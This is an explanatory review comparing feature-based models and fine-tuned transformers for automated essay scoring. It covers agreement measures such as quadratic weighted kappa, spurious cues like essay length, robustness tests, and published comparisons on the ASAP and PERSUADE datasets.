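# Reliance on spurious cues in text scoring: fine-tuned transformers and feature-based models compared

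## Two ways to score a text by machine

Automated text scoring uses computer programs to score written responses, usually students' essays and short answers on tests. In essay scoring, the program estimates the quality of the writing, and in content scoring, it estimates whether a short answer is correct. Developers fit a statistical model to responses that people have already scored, then use the model to score new ones. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began work on the first such system, Project Essay Grade, in 1964.

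There are two main ways to build the model. A feature-based model measures properties of a text that people have chosen, such as length, error count or word rarity, and combines the measurements with a statistical formula. A fine-tuned transformer is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of ordinary text and then train further on scored responses. Fitting either model favours any cue, meaning any property of a text that helps predict its score. That includes spurious cues, which predict scores in the training data but are not part of the construct (the ability or quality that the score should measure).

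Suppose both designs score the same student response. The writing prompt asks whether schools should open later in the day, and human raters give each response a 1, 2 or 3. The student writes, "Schools should start later. Students are tired in the morning, and tired students dont learn much." The raters give it a 2.

### Feature-based models

A feature-based model scores a text from measurements of its features. Here, a program counts 16 words in the response, finds that they average 5.0 letters, and flags one error, the missing apostrophe in "dont". The model then multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The calculation below uses invented weights.

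| Measurement | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 0.4 |
| Number of words | 16 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Average letters per word | 5.0 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Errors | 1 | −0.30 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | 2.4 |

The sum rounds to 2, which matches the raters' score. If the student copies out the whole response again, the word count doubles to 32, the errors double to 2, and the average word length stays the same. The sum rises to 2.9 and the score to 3, although the argument has not changed.

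In a real system the weights usually come from multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring the weighted sums closest to the human scores in a training sample. Ben-Simon and Bennett point out in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* that developers usually run this regression separately for each prompt, so the weights, and even the choice of features, can differ between prompts.

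Page acknowledged that his method was indirect. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he called the qualities human judges care about "trins", for intrinsic variables, and the computer's measurable stand-ins "proxes", for approximations. According to *Approaches to the Computerized Assessment of Free Text Responses*, essay length stood in for fluency, for example, and variation in word length for diction. Page's first trial used 30 proxes on 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers. Variation in word length had the highest correlation with the teachers' judgments, at .53, compared with .34 for the number of commas and .32 for the number of words. The weighted combination of all 30 proxes reached .71. A comma count can help predict a grade even if commas don't make an essay good, and Page's stated aim at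 this stage was to simulate the human rating, with little concern for how the rater had arrived at it.

Later developers tried to bring the measurements closer to the construct. The best documented example is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used since 1999. Its uses have included the GRE and TOEFL iBT admissions tests, according to *Automated Essay Scoring with the E-rater System*. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features:

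- Four are rates of problems in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program divides the counts by the number of words, because raw counts rise with length.
- Two concern structure. One compares the essay with a five-paragraph template of introduction, supported main points and conclusion, and the other is the average length of those elements.
- Two concern words in general: how advanced the vocabulary is, and how long the words are.
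- Two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same prompt that people have already scored.

The program puts all ten features on a common scale, takes their weighted average, and rescales the result to match the mean and spread of a human rater's scores. ETS can set the weights by regression or by expert judgment. In Attali and Burstein's regressions, the two structural features generally carried the most weight, and the two prompt-specific vocabulary features together accounted for about 15% of the total.

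Many papers also use "classical" or "shallow" for a different kind of model that counts n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. For example, "tired students" is a word n-gram of length two, and "tire" is a character n-gram of length four. Mayfield and Black (2020) built a typical n-gram model in *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?*. Their model records which single words and word pairs occur in an essay, and they describe common extensions that add sequences of characters and parts of speech. Even after they discarded every n-gram that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, thousands remained.

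Designed measurements and n-gram counts capture different cues. An error rate has the same meaning whatever the essay is about, but an n-gram model can give the word "tired" a positive weight simply because several high-scoring students happened to use it. A model with a dozen designed measurements cannot learn that coincidence unless one of the measurements compares vocabularies, as two of e-rater's do. Published comparisons often group the two kinds of input together. *The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines* (2021) treats word frequencies and hand-crafted features as one design, and *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) lists e-rater among the n-gram systems. The "linguistic features" that Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* include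 word counts as well as spelling errors and sentence lengths. Results reported under such labels are weak evidence about designed features alone.

### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer needs no list of measurements. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "decompose" can become "de", "com" and "pose" (Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari, in Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, 2023). In the student's response, common words such as "tired" would stay whole, while "dont" might split into "don" and "t".

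The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention recalculates every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the text, so after several layers the vector for "learn" reflects the "dont" before it. Word order also affects the vectors, whereas it makes no difference to a count of words or errors. Most scoring studies start from a model called BERT, whose smaller standard version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million adjustable weights.

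Training happens in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabeled text and no essay scores. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid some of the tokens and adjusted the network's weights until it predicted the missing ones well from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another. The text, about 3.3 billion words, came from books and English Wikipedia. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari note that such sources are more formal than test-takers' writing, and that the effect of this mismatch on scoring is still unclear.

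The second stage is fine-tuning, and Boquio and Naval (2024), in *Beyond Canonical Fine-tuning*, set out the usual recipe for essays. The tokeniser places a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker's vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole response. This is the pooled representation. (Averaging the vectors of all the tokens is a common alternative.) A small extra layer, the scoring head, turns the pooled vector $x$ into a single number between 0 and 1:

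$$s(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W \cdot x + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are weights that start out untrained, and the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers rescale the human scores to the same range, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the invented scale become 0, 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the scoring head first gives the student's response 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.8. The target is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.16. The loss is the average of these errors over a batch of responses. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training program then slightly adjusts every weight, in both the scoring head and the layers beneath it, in the direction that lowers the loss. The program goes through the whole training set several times. By the end, the response might receive 0.55, which converts to 2.1 and rounds to 2.

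This version treats scoring as regression, the prediction of a quantity, but developers can also treat it as classification. Mayfield and Black gave BERT one output for each possible score. For the student's response, the three outputs might be probabilities of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, and the model would choose the most probable score, 2. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the human rater's score. In its plain form, classification ignores the order of the scores, so mistaking a 1 for a 3 is penalized no more than mistaking it for a 2. Wang and colleagues avoided this by encoding the scores to preserve their order. The older designs can also use either method. Page used regression, and Mayfield and Black's n-gram model is a classifier.

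Some systems use a pretrained transformer without fine-tuning it. They run each response through the network once, keep the pooled vector, and use its numbers as features in a separate statistical model. Mayfield and Black tried this with BERT and logistic regression, and the combination agreed with human scores less well than fine-tuned BERT did on all five prompts in their study. Wang and colleagues passed vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (the last two are later networks of the same family) to gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. They describe the combination under the heading of feature-based models, but nobody designed these features or can say what any single number in the vector measures.

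With a frozen network, training on scored responses can change only how much weight the final model gives to information already in the vector from pretraining. Fine-tuning can also change the vector to capture whatever predicts the scores, whether that is the quality of an argument or a quirk of the training sample. Findings about spurious cues in frozen networks therefore may not apply to fine-tuned ones, or vice versa.

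BERT and most of its relatives accept at most 512 tokens, partly because attention relates every token to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the length. The invented response is well under this limit, but many real essays exceed it. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari counted tokens in a widely used set of essays on eight prompts. No essays were over the limit for two of the prompts, but 692 of 1,783 were for another, and 587 of 723 were for the prompt with the longest essays.

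The simplest way to handle a text that is too long for a transformer is to cut it. Boquio and Naval kept only the first 510 tokens, because special markers take up two places in the input. Other networks, such as Longformer and BigBird, accept 4,096 tokens. A feature-based model has no comparable limit and measures the whole essay. If an experiment adds material to the end of a long text, a transformer that truncates its input may return exactly the same score because the addition was cut off. The unchanged score is then no evidence that the model can tell good material from bad.

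### Agreement and data

Researchers usually judge both kinds of scorer by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between two sets of ordered scores. Its formula is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible scores, $O_{ij}$ is the number of responses to which the human gave $i$ and the machine gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number that chance would produce if the two sets of scores were unrelated. To obtain $E_{ij}$, one multiplies the row total by the column total and divides by the number of responses. The next table shows 20 invented responses, with the chance figures in brackets.

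| | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Machine: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 4 (1.25) | 1 (2.5) | 0 (1.25) | 5 |
| Human: 2 | 1 (2.5) | 8 (5) | 1 (2.5) | 10 |
| Human: 3 | 0 (1.25) | 1 (2.5) | 4 (1.25) | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

With three possible scores, a miss by one point has a weight of 1/4 and a miss by two points has a weight of 1. The four observed misses are all by one point, so the numerator is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The denominator uses the misses expected by chance, 10 by one point and 2.5 by two, and is 10 × 1/4 + 2.5 × 1 = 5. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

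Suppose a second machine makes only two mistakes, giving a 3 to one response that deserved a 1 and a 1 to another that deserved a 3. Its totals are the same as the first machine's and its exact agreement is better, at 18 of 20 against 16, but its QWK is lower, at 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. This happens because the numerator is the sum of squared errors divided by a constant, as Vaughn and Justice (2015) show in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*.

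A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and negative values are possible. Operational use commonly requires a QWK of at least .70 between machine and human scores. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) mentions one known weakness, the measure's sensitivity to how scores are spread over the scale. For the study of spurious cues, the main weakness is that QWK compares only scores, so it cannot distinguish a machine that tracks the argument from one that tracks the word count. Attali and Burstein cite as a common finding that scores based on length alone can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other.

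Much of the evidence comes from four public datasets. The ASAP essays come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. Students in grades 7 to 10 wrote these roughly 13,000 essays on eight prompts, with score scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. The ASAP short answers come from a companion contest in content scoring. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) reports that this contest also used QWK as its official measure. PERSUADE 2.0 contains more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Learning Agency Lab AES 2.0, from a 2024 Kaggle contest, contains about 24,000 argumentative essays scored from 1 to 6, with 17,307 of them in the training set.

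The last two datasets overlap, because most of the 2024 contest's data is shared with PERSUADE. Wang and colleagues describe a leading contest entry that trained first on this shared part and then on the remainder, which was closer to the hidden test set. Because of the overlap, similar results on the two datasets are not fully independent confirmation.

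## What makes a cue spurious and how reliance is measured

Test theorists, who study what test scores mean, use the term construct-irrelevant variance for the fault of rewarding the wrong property of a text. Machine-learning researchers call it reliance on a spurious correlation. The two ideas overlap, but a cue can count as a fault under one and not the other.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described construct-irrelevant variance as reliable (systematic, not random) variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. It can make scores too low or too high. If a history test has very difficult reading passages, poor readers get scores that are too low for their knowledge of history. If a reading test uses a passage that some students already know, their scores are too high. A scoring program can cause both errors, for example by deducting points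 for spelling in a science answer and by giving extra points to students who pad their essays.

Human scores can contain the same contamination. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing organisations should show that their human rating process minimises it through rater training, sample responses and continued monitoring. If raters still give extra credit for length, a program trained on their scores will learn to do the same.

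In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is coincidental or due to an outside factor that affects both variables, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. The papers more often judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data (44%), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether using it causes harm (28%) or whether a person would use it (18%). Some papers applied more than one of these criteria.

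One criterion treats a cue as spurious only if it stops predicting scores on new data. Messick's criterion is stricter. Suppose a college uses a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading to predict success in a course that also demands a lot of reading. The reading demand helps the prediction but distorts the test as a measure of knowledge. Essay length could likewise predict human scores in every dataset without being part of writing quality. The stricter criterion suits scoring better because people take a score to describe the student's writing, not only to predict what a rater would have given. By that criterion, a cue is spurious if changing it alone should leave the score unchanged, however well it predicts.

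A model can also give too much weight to a cue that is relevant. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". The rating is useful evidence when the rest of the review is ambiguous, but it can mislead a model when the rest is clearly negative. They propose that the effect of a cue on the model's output should equal its effect on the correct label. If $T$ is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and $X$ is the rest of the text, the model $f$ has the average learned effect

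$$\tau_f = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X,1) - f(X,0)\right]$$

The true effect $\tau$ is the same average calculated with correct labels. For a spurious cue, $\tau$ is zero, so any learned effect $\tau_f$ is an error. For a relevant cue, the error is the difference between $\tau_f$ and $\tau$.

### Three hard cases

Length is hard to classify as a spurious or legitimate cue because an essay with three developed reasons needs more words than an essay with one. Cutting words usually cuts ideas too, so a lower score after a cut does not show that the model relies on length. Adding words while keeping the ideas the same is a fairer test. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) did this with a situational judgement test, which asks students how they would handle, for example, a conflict in a group project. The scorer uses a large language model to extract features and a regression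 to weight them, so it is neither a fine-tuned transformer nor a conventional feature-based model. Restating the scenario made the average response 77% longer but left the mean score almost unchanged, from 3.11 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental increased length by only 22% but raised the mean to 3.28. This rise is not clearly an error, because the sentence has some relevant content.

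Spelling is part of the construct in a language test but not in a test of judgement, so Walsh and Ivan wanted their scorer to ignore it. They changed characters at random, and the mean score stayed within 0.13 points of the original until they had changed more than 30% of them. In a language test, the same stability would be a serious failure. At 45%, the mean fell to 1.98, but a person can hardly read such text, so the edit had removed content as well as correct spelling.

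Topic vocabulary matters more when the score concerns content. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) uses the question of what pandas like to eat. "Bamboo" alone is a correct answer, and "Pendas are eating bambboo" is still acceptable, because content scoring usually ignores errors that leave the meaning clear. But a student who writes "banana bamboo carrots grass" is guessing. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such cues by their necessity and sufficiency. A cue is necessary to the extent that replacing it would change the correct label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to another text would produce that label. "Bamboo" is close to necessary here but not sufficient. The paper counts any cue with low sufficiency as spurious, including many that a good scorer has to use.

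When the score is for writing quality, there is much less reason for the same kind of word to affect it. A student can argue well for a later school day without using the word "tired", for instance by discussing bus timetables. But an essay with no words about schools is probably off topic, so topic vocabulary is still somewhat relevant.

No statistical test can settle these cases. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. In machine learning, *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) similarly argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness depends on knowledge of the task.

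### Correlation and reliance

People often treat the following three claims about length as one:

- Longer essays receive higher human scores.
- The model gives higher scores to longer essays.
- If someone lengthens an essay and changes nothing else, the model gives it a higher score.

Only evidence that lengthening an essay changes its score shows that a model relies on length. A correlation between length and the model's scores is not enough, because we would expect one from any accurate scorer if human scores rise with length. A model that reproduced every human score exactly would show the same correlation, even if it responded only to the quality of the argument.

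A model can also rely on a cue that is not correlated with the label. Eisenstein shows this with invented restaurant reviews. Suppose half of the positive reviews use a plain phrase such as "was delicious" and half use a negated one such as "wasn't disappointing", and the negative reviews are split in the same way. "Wasn't" is then equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it is not correlated with the label. But changing "wasn't" to "was" reverses the meaning, so a good model has to rely on it.

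Reliance on a cue is not always a fault. Editing an essay can show that the model uses a cue, but someone still has to judge whether the cue is part of the construct being measured. It is also hard to change only one feature of an essay at a time. Repeating the full text doubles an essay's length but also makes it repetitive, and a lower score might be a reasonable response to the repetition.

### Measures of reliance

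Suppose a program scores short science answers from 0 to 6, with decimals allowed. A tester copies five answers and scores both the originals and the copies.

| Answer | Original | Copied out twice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 1.57 | 0.16 |

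**Mean score change.** For $n$ responses $x_i$ with edited versions $x_i'$, this is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right]$$

The mean change in score here is 0.3 points. This is the easiest measure to interpret, but increases and decreases can cancel out. If an edit raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean change is zero although every score has changed. The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, would reveal this.

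**Standardised effect size.** Dividing the mean change by a standard deviation allows comparison between tests with different scales. The result, usually called Cohen's $d$, depends heavily on which standard deviation one uses. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives these two versions, among others:

$$d_{av} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{(SD_{\text{original}} + SD_{\text{edited}})/2}, \qquad d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{SD_{\text{change}}}$$

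In the example, $d_{av}$ is 0.3/1.58 = 0.19 and $d_z$ is 0.3/0.158 = 1.90, ten times as large. By the usual benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.8 is large), which Lakens considers arbitrary, the edit has a small effect when measured by $d_{av}$ and a very large one when measured by $d_z$.

The two versions answer different questions. $d_{av}$ compares the change with the differences between students' scores. $d_z$ measures how consistent the change is, and *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes it as a signal-to-noise measure. When the original and edited scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of $r$, Lakens's formulas imply that

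$$\frac{d_z}{d_{av}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

This ratio is about 3.2 when $r$ is .95 and 5 when $r$ is .98. Correlations this high are likely in this kind of experiment because an edited essay is often nearly identical to the original.

Published labels do not always make clear which standard deviation was used. Walsh and Ivan report a "paired Cohen's $d$" of −0.97 for the answers with 45% of their characters altered. The mean fell by 1.13 points and the pooled standard deviation of the scores was about 1.16, which gives −0.97, so their figure is comparable with $d_{av}$, not $d_z$. They also sampled responses almost evenly across the score scale, which usually gives a wider spread of scores than ordinary test-takers produce, and so a smaller $d$ for the same change in points.

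**Adversarial rejection rate.** Ding and colleagues give a content scorer answers that are certainly worthless, such as random characters or shuffled words, and count how many receive zero:

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \frac{\text{worthless answers that receive 0}}{\text{all worthless answers}}$$

If the invented program gives zero to 70 of 100 worthless answers, its rejection rate is 70%. The measure treats an answer that receives one point the same as one that receives full marks. It also does not identify the cue behind a mistake, because it does not compare texts that differ only in that cue.

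**Accuracy where cue and label disagree.** Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, noticed that the name "Spielberg" predicts positive film reviews. They measured accuracy separately on texts where such a word points to the correct label and on texts where it points to the wrong one, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film. If $D$ is the set of texts on which cue and label disagree, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction, then

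$$\mathrm{Acc}_D = \frac{\text{number of texts in } D \text{ with } \hat{y}_i = y_i}{\text{number of texts in } D}$$

Suppose the invented program also makes pass–fail decisions on 100 answers. In 80 of them, length agrees with the human decision, meaning the human passed a long answer or failed a short one, and the program gets 78 of these right (97.5%). In the other 20, the human passed a short answer or failed a long one, and the program gets only 8 right (40%).

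Such a gap suggests reliance on length but does not prove it, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The cue was the number of words the two sentences share, because a high number tends to predict that one follows from the other. On sentence pairs that share many words although neither follows from the other, accuracy was 56.2% in one test set and 93.6% in another. The first set also contained unfamiliar grammar, which may explain part of the lower accuracy.

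### Overstability and oversensitivity

A scorer is overstable if its score stays nearly the same after an alteration that should change it. It is oversensitive if its score changes a lot after an alteration that should hardly matter. One model can have both faults, because they concern different alterations.

In the feature-based calculation for the school essay, for example, shuffling all the words leaves the weighted sum at 2.4 and the score at 2, although the essay no longer makes sense. Adding the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" raises the average word length from 5.0 to 6.7 letters and the sum to 2.96, so the score becomes 3.

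Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found the same combination in a scorer that uses BERT's pooled vectors and has an average QWK of .74 on the ASAP essays. Shuffling the sentences changed its scores by only about 3%. But adding three words, chosen by searching for short sequences that would raise scores, raised the scores of 46% to 89% of essays, depending on the prompt. The researchers mention that they tried fine-tuning as an alternative and found no significant difference, so these results appear to come from BERT without fine-tuning.

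Calling a score overstable requires a judgement about how it should have changed. Singla and colleagues therefore showed two experienced raters samples of the altered essays. Both raters always said that the scores of the shuffled essays should fall. They recommended a small decrease for the essays with a few added words, although these words had often raised the machine's score.

### Why a random test split hides reliance

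Developers usually set aside a random part of their scored responses and calculate QWK on it. This test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a cue that predicts scores in one also predicts them in the other. Wang and Culotta point out that relying on such a cue often doesn't harm accuracy under these conditions.

The invented pass–fail results show how large the hidden problem can be. The program makes 14 mistakes in 100 answers, 7 in each direction, and half of the answers deserve to pass. Chance would produce 50 mistakes, so QWK is 1 − 14/50 = .72, above the common operational threshold of .70. Suppose students then learn to pad weak answers, so that length agrees with the correct decision only half the time. If half of the answers still deserve to pass and accuracy within each group stays the same, the same program makes about 31 mistakes in 100 and its QWK falls to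 about .38.

A model with a higher QWK than another does not necessarily rely less on spurious cues. Ding and colleagues tested an n-gram classifier and a recurrent network, an older neural design, on the ASAP short answers. Neither was a fine-tuned transformer. The network had the higher QWK, .77 against .67, but rejected an average of 53% of worthless answers, compared with 77% for the classifier.

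QWK can also be higher for the wrong model if the human raters reward an irrelevant cue, because a model that copies their habit will agree with them more closely than one that ignores the cue.

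## Agreement with human scores on ordinary responses

On ordinary responses, fine-tuned transformers and older models usually agree with human raters about equally well. In most published comparisons, their QWK differs by around .05 or less, and the older model sometimes does better. But few of these studies compare a model that uses only designed features with a fine-tuned transformer, and most vary something besides the kind of model, such as how much of each essay the model received.

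### Fine-tuned BERT and word counts

By 2020, most language-processing researchers recommended fine-tuned transformers for classifying text, and Mayfield and Black asked whether essay scoring should use them too. They used five of the eight ASAP prompts, leaving out the three with scales of ten or more points. They trained a separate model for each prompt, which had about 1,800 essays. They tested with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the essays into five parts and uses each part once as the test set. In each round, they used about 1,150 essays to train BERT, 300 to decide when to stop training and 360 to test it.

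The older model was a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats the presence or absence of each n-gram as separate evidence for each possible score. The table shows QWK by prompt. The BERT row is for the training schedule with the slightly higher average.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | .80 | .77 | .85 | .74 | .74 | .78 |
| Best commercial or research system, 2012 | .74 | .75 | .82 | .83 | .78 | .78 |
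| N-gram model | .71 | .71 | .78 | .80 | .79 | .76 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | .64 | .71 | .82 | .81 | .79 | .75 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | .61 | .59 | .75 | .75 | .74 | .69 |

On prompts 5 and 6, both models agree with the human scores more closely than two raters agree with each other. This is possible because the final human score combines two ratings, using a procedure to settle disagreements, so it contains less random error than a single rating.

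The n-gram model took 111 seconds for the whole experiment, about three-quarters of it spent labelling parts of speech. BERT took 3,148 seconds with the faster schedule and 11,519 with the slower one, roughly 30 to 100 times as long. Mayfield and Black concluded that the extra computing time was hard to justify for scoring alone.

The result provides little evidence about designed features, because the n-gram model had none. The closest thing to a test of them is the row for 2012, when no system could have used BERT. That row gives the score of the best of nine systems separately for each prompt, so it overstates how well any single system did.

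Truncation may also have lowered BERT's agreement with human scores on prompt 2, where essays average 378 words, compared with 98 to 152 on the other four prompts. Without prompt 2, BERT's mean agreement is .78 and the n-gram model's is .77.

BERT's results also depend on how carefully researchers train it. Mayfield and Black expected more tuning to improve theirs, and cite another team that gained .01 to .02 this way. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a 2022 survey since updated to cover work up to May 2026, Scherp, Diera and colleagues found that published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same data differed by up to 13 percentage points. They point to learning rates and other training choices as likely causes. They rate fine-tuned transformers as generally strong text classifiers, but note that simple word-count models also do consistently well and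 that recent papers tend to leave them out. A difference of a few hundredths between one BERT run and one older model is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

Transformers clearly outperformed feature-based models in *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models*, a German study of politeness. Vocational trainees wrote 2,088 emails in a simulated office task, and raters labelled 92.5% of them polite. The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the emails and tested them on the other 627, of which 46 were impolite. They fine-tuned two German versions of BERT with standard settings. With only two categories, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa.

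| | Impolite emails detected (of 46) | Polite emails misclassified (of 581) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count regression | 31 | 87 | .30 |
| German BERT, 2019 | 29 | 35 | .52 |
| German BERT, 2020 | 32 | 24 | .59 |

All three models detected about the same number of impolite emails. The transformers' advantage came almost entirely from misclassifying fewer polite ones.

The regression was a weak baseline. The researchers removed common words and reduced the rest to their stems. They then represented each email by two numbers, the total frequency of its words in polite training emails and the same total for impolite ones. They point out that stemming typically removes the difference between formal and informal German, and the two totals do not reflect word order. A designer who wanted to measure politeness would probably start with the form of address. The study therefore shows that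 BERT can beat a crude word count at judging politeness, but not how it would compare with features designed for the task.

The same study illustrates the limits of human scores as a standard. The 2020 model made 554 predictions with at least 95% confidence, and 11 of them disagreed with the raters. The researchers reread those 11 emails and decided that the raters had misapplied the guidelines in every case. They did not report rechecking the confident predictions that agreed with the raters, so any human errors that the model reproduced there would have gone unnoticed.

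### Designed features and frozen embeddings

Lohmann, Junge and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, give a better test of designed features, although not of fine-tuned transformers. They used two ASAP prompts and two prompts answered in English by German and Swiss students, with 1,112 to 1,800 essays per prompt. Human raters scored separate traits, such as content, organisation and language quality, with five traits for each ASAP prompt and three for each of the others, giving 16 combinations of prompt and trait.

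For each combination, they trained a small neural network on one of three inputs: 220 features covering length, errors, vocabulary, cohesion, syntax and similar properties; a vector of 768 numbers from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT; or both together. They also fitted ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small, to the features and to n-grams. They used five-fold cross-validation for all the models.

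| Input and method | Mean QWK over 16 combinations |
|---|---|
| N-grams, ridge regression | .43 |
| 220 features, ridge regression | .61 |
| 220 features, neural network | .61 |
| DistilBERT vector, neural network | .56 |
| Features and vector, neural network | .64 |

The features beat the DistilBERT vector in 11 of the 16 combinations, and the hybrid had the highest QWK of the three neural networks in 12. No difference among the three was statistically significant.

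Most of the gap between the features and the vector comes from one trait. For organisation in the second-language essays, the features reached .48 and .52 on the two prompts, and the vector only .17 and .19. Without these two results, the features average .63 and the vector .62. The researchers suggest that the vector carries little information about an essay's layout, whereas the feature set includes the number of paragraphs. Consistent with this, organisation scores improved most consistently when the researchers added length features to the vector.

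The large gap between n-grams and designed features is a reason not to treat them as one "classical" approach. N-grams performed far worse in this study, but about as well as BERT in Mayfield and Black's. This difference could have several causes, since the studies used different algorithms and different kinds of score.

Lohmann and colleagues kept DistilBERT frozen in the main experiments. They justified this partly by citing Mayfield and Black's view that fine-tuning hardly improves agreement. But in the results they cite, the best fine-tuned BERT beat the frozen one by .05 to .12 on every prompt.

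Also training DistilBERT's last layer, as reported in an appendix, lowered QWK in 13 of the 16 combinations, including a drop from .67 to .54 on one ASAP trait, possibly because the training sets were too small or the training settings unsuitable. These results do not show how a fully fine-tuned network would have compared with the 220 features.

### Long essays

The strongest recent result for features comes from Wang and colleagues. They split the 17,307 training essays of Learning Agency Lab AES 2.0 into 13,845 for training, 1,731 for validation and 1,731 for testing. They also evaluated on the contest's test set, whose human scores are not public.

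| Model | QWK, own test set | QWK, contest test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | .760 | .767 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | .760 | .793 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | .769 | .756 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 | .790 | .784 |
| BERT vectors, gradient boosting | .781 | .735 |
| RoBERTa vectors, gradient boosting | .783 | .754 |
| DeBERTa vectors, gradient boosting | .812 | .776 |
| Vectors from several networks, neural network | .815 | .807 |
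| Linguistic features, voting ensemble | .822 | .840 |

The ensemble in the last row combines the predictions of a neural network and two versions of gradient boosting by vote. Its agreement with human scores was .032 higher than the best fine-tuned transformer's on the researchers' own test set and .047 higher on the contest's.

Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably noise. The standard error of a correlation of .80 in a sample of 1,731 is about .009, and QWK should vary by a similar amount. RoBERTa's QWK differs by .033 between the two test sets, and DeBERTa vectors with gradient boosting scored higher than fine-tuned DeBERTa on one set and lower on the other. The feature ensemble ranked first on both sets, so its lead is unlikely to be chance, though it may have causes other than the use of features.

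One possible cause is truncation. The fine-tuned transformers received at most 512 tokens of each essay, while the features came from the whole essay. Nearly 16% of the essays have more than 512 words, and a text usually has more tokens than words, so the transformers missed the end of at least that many.

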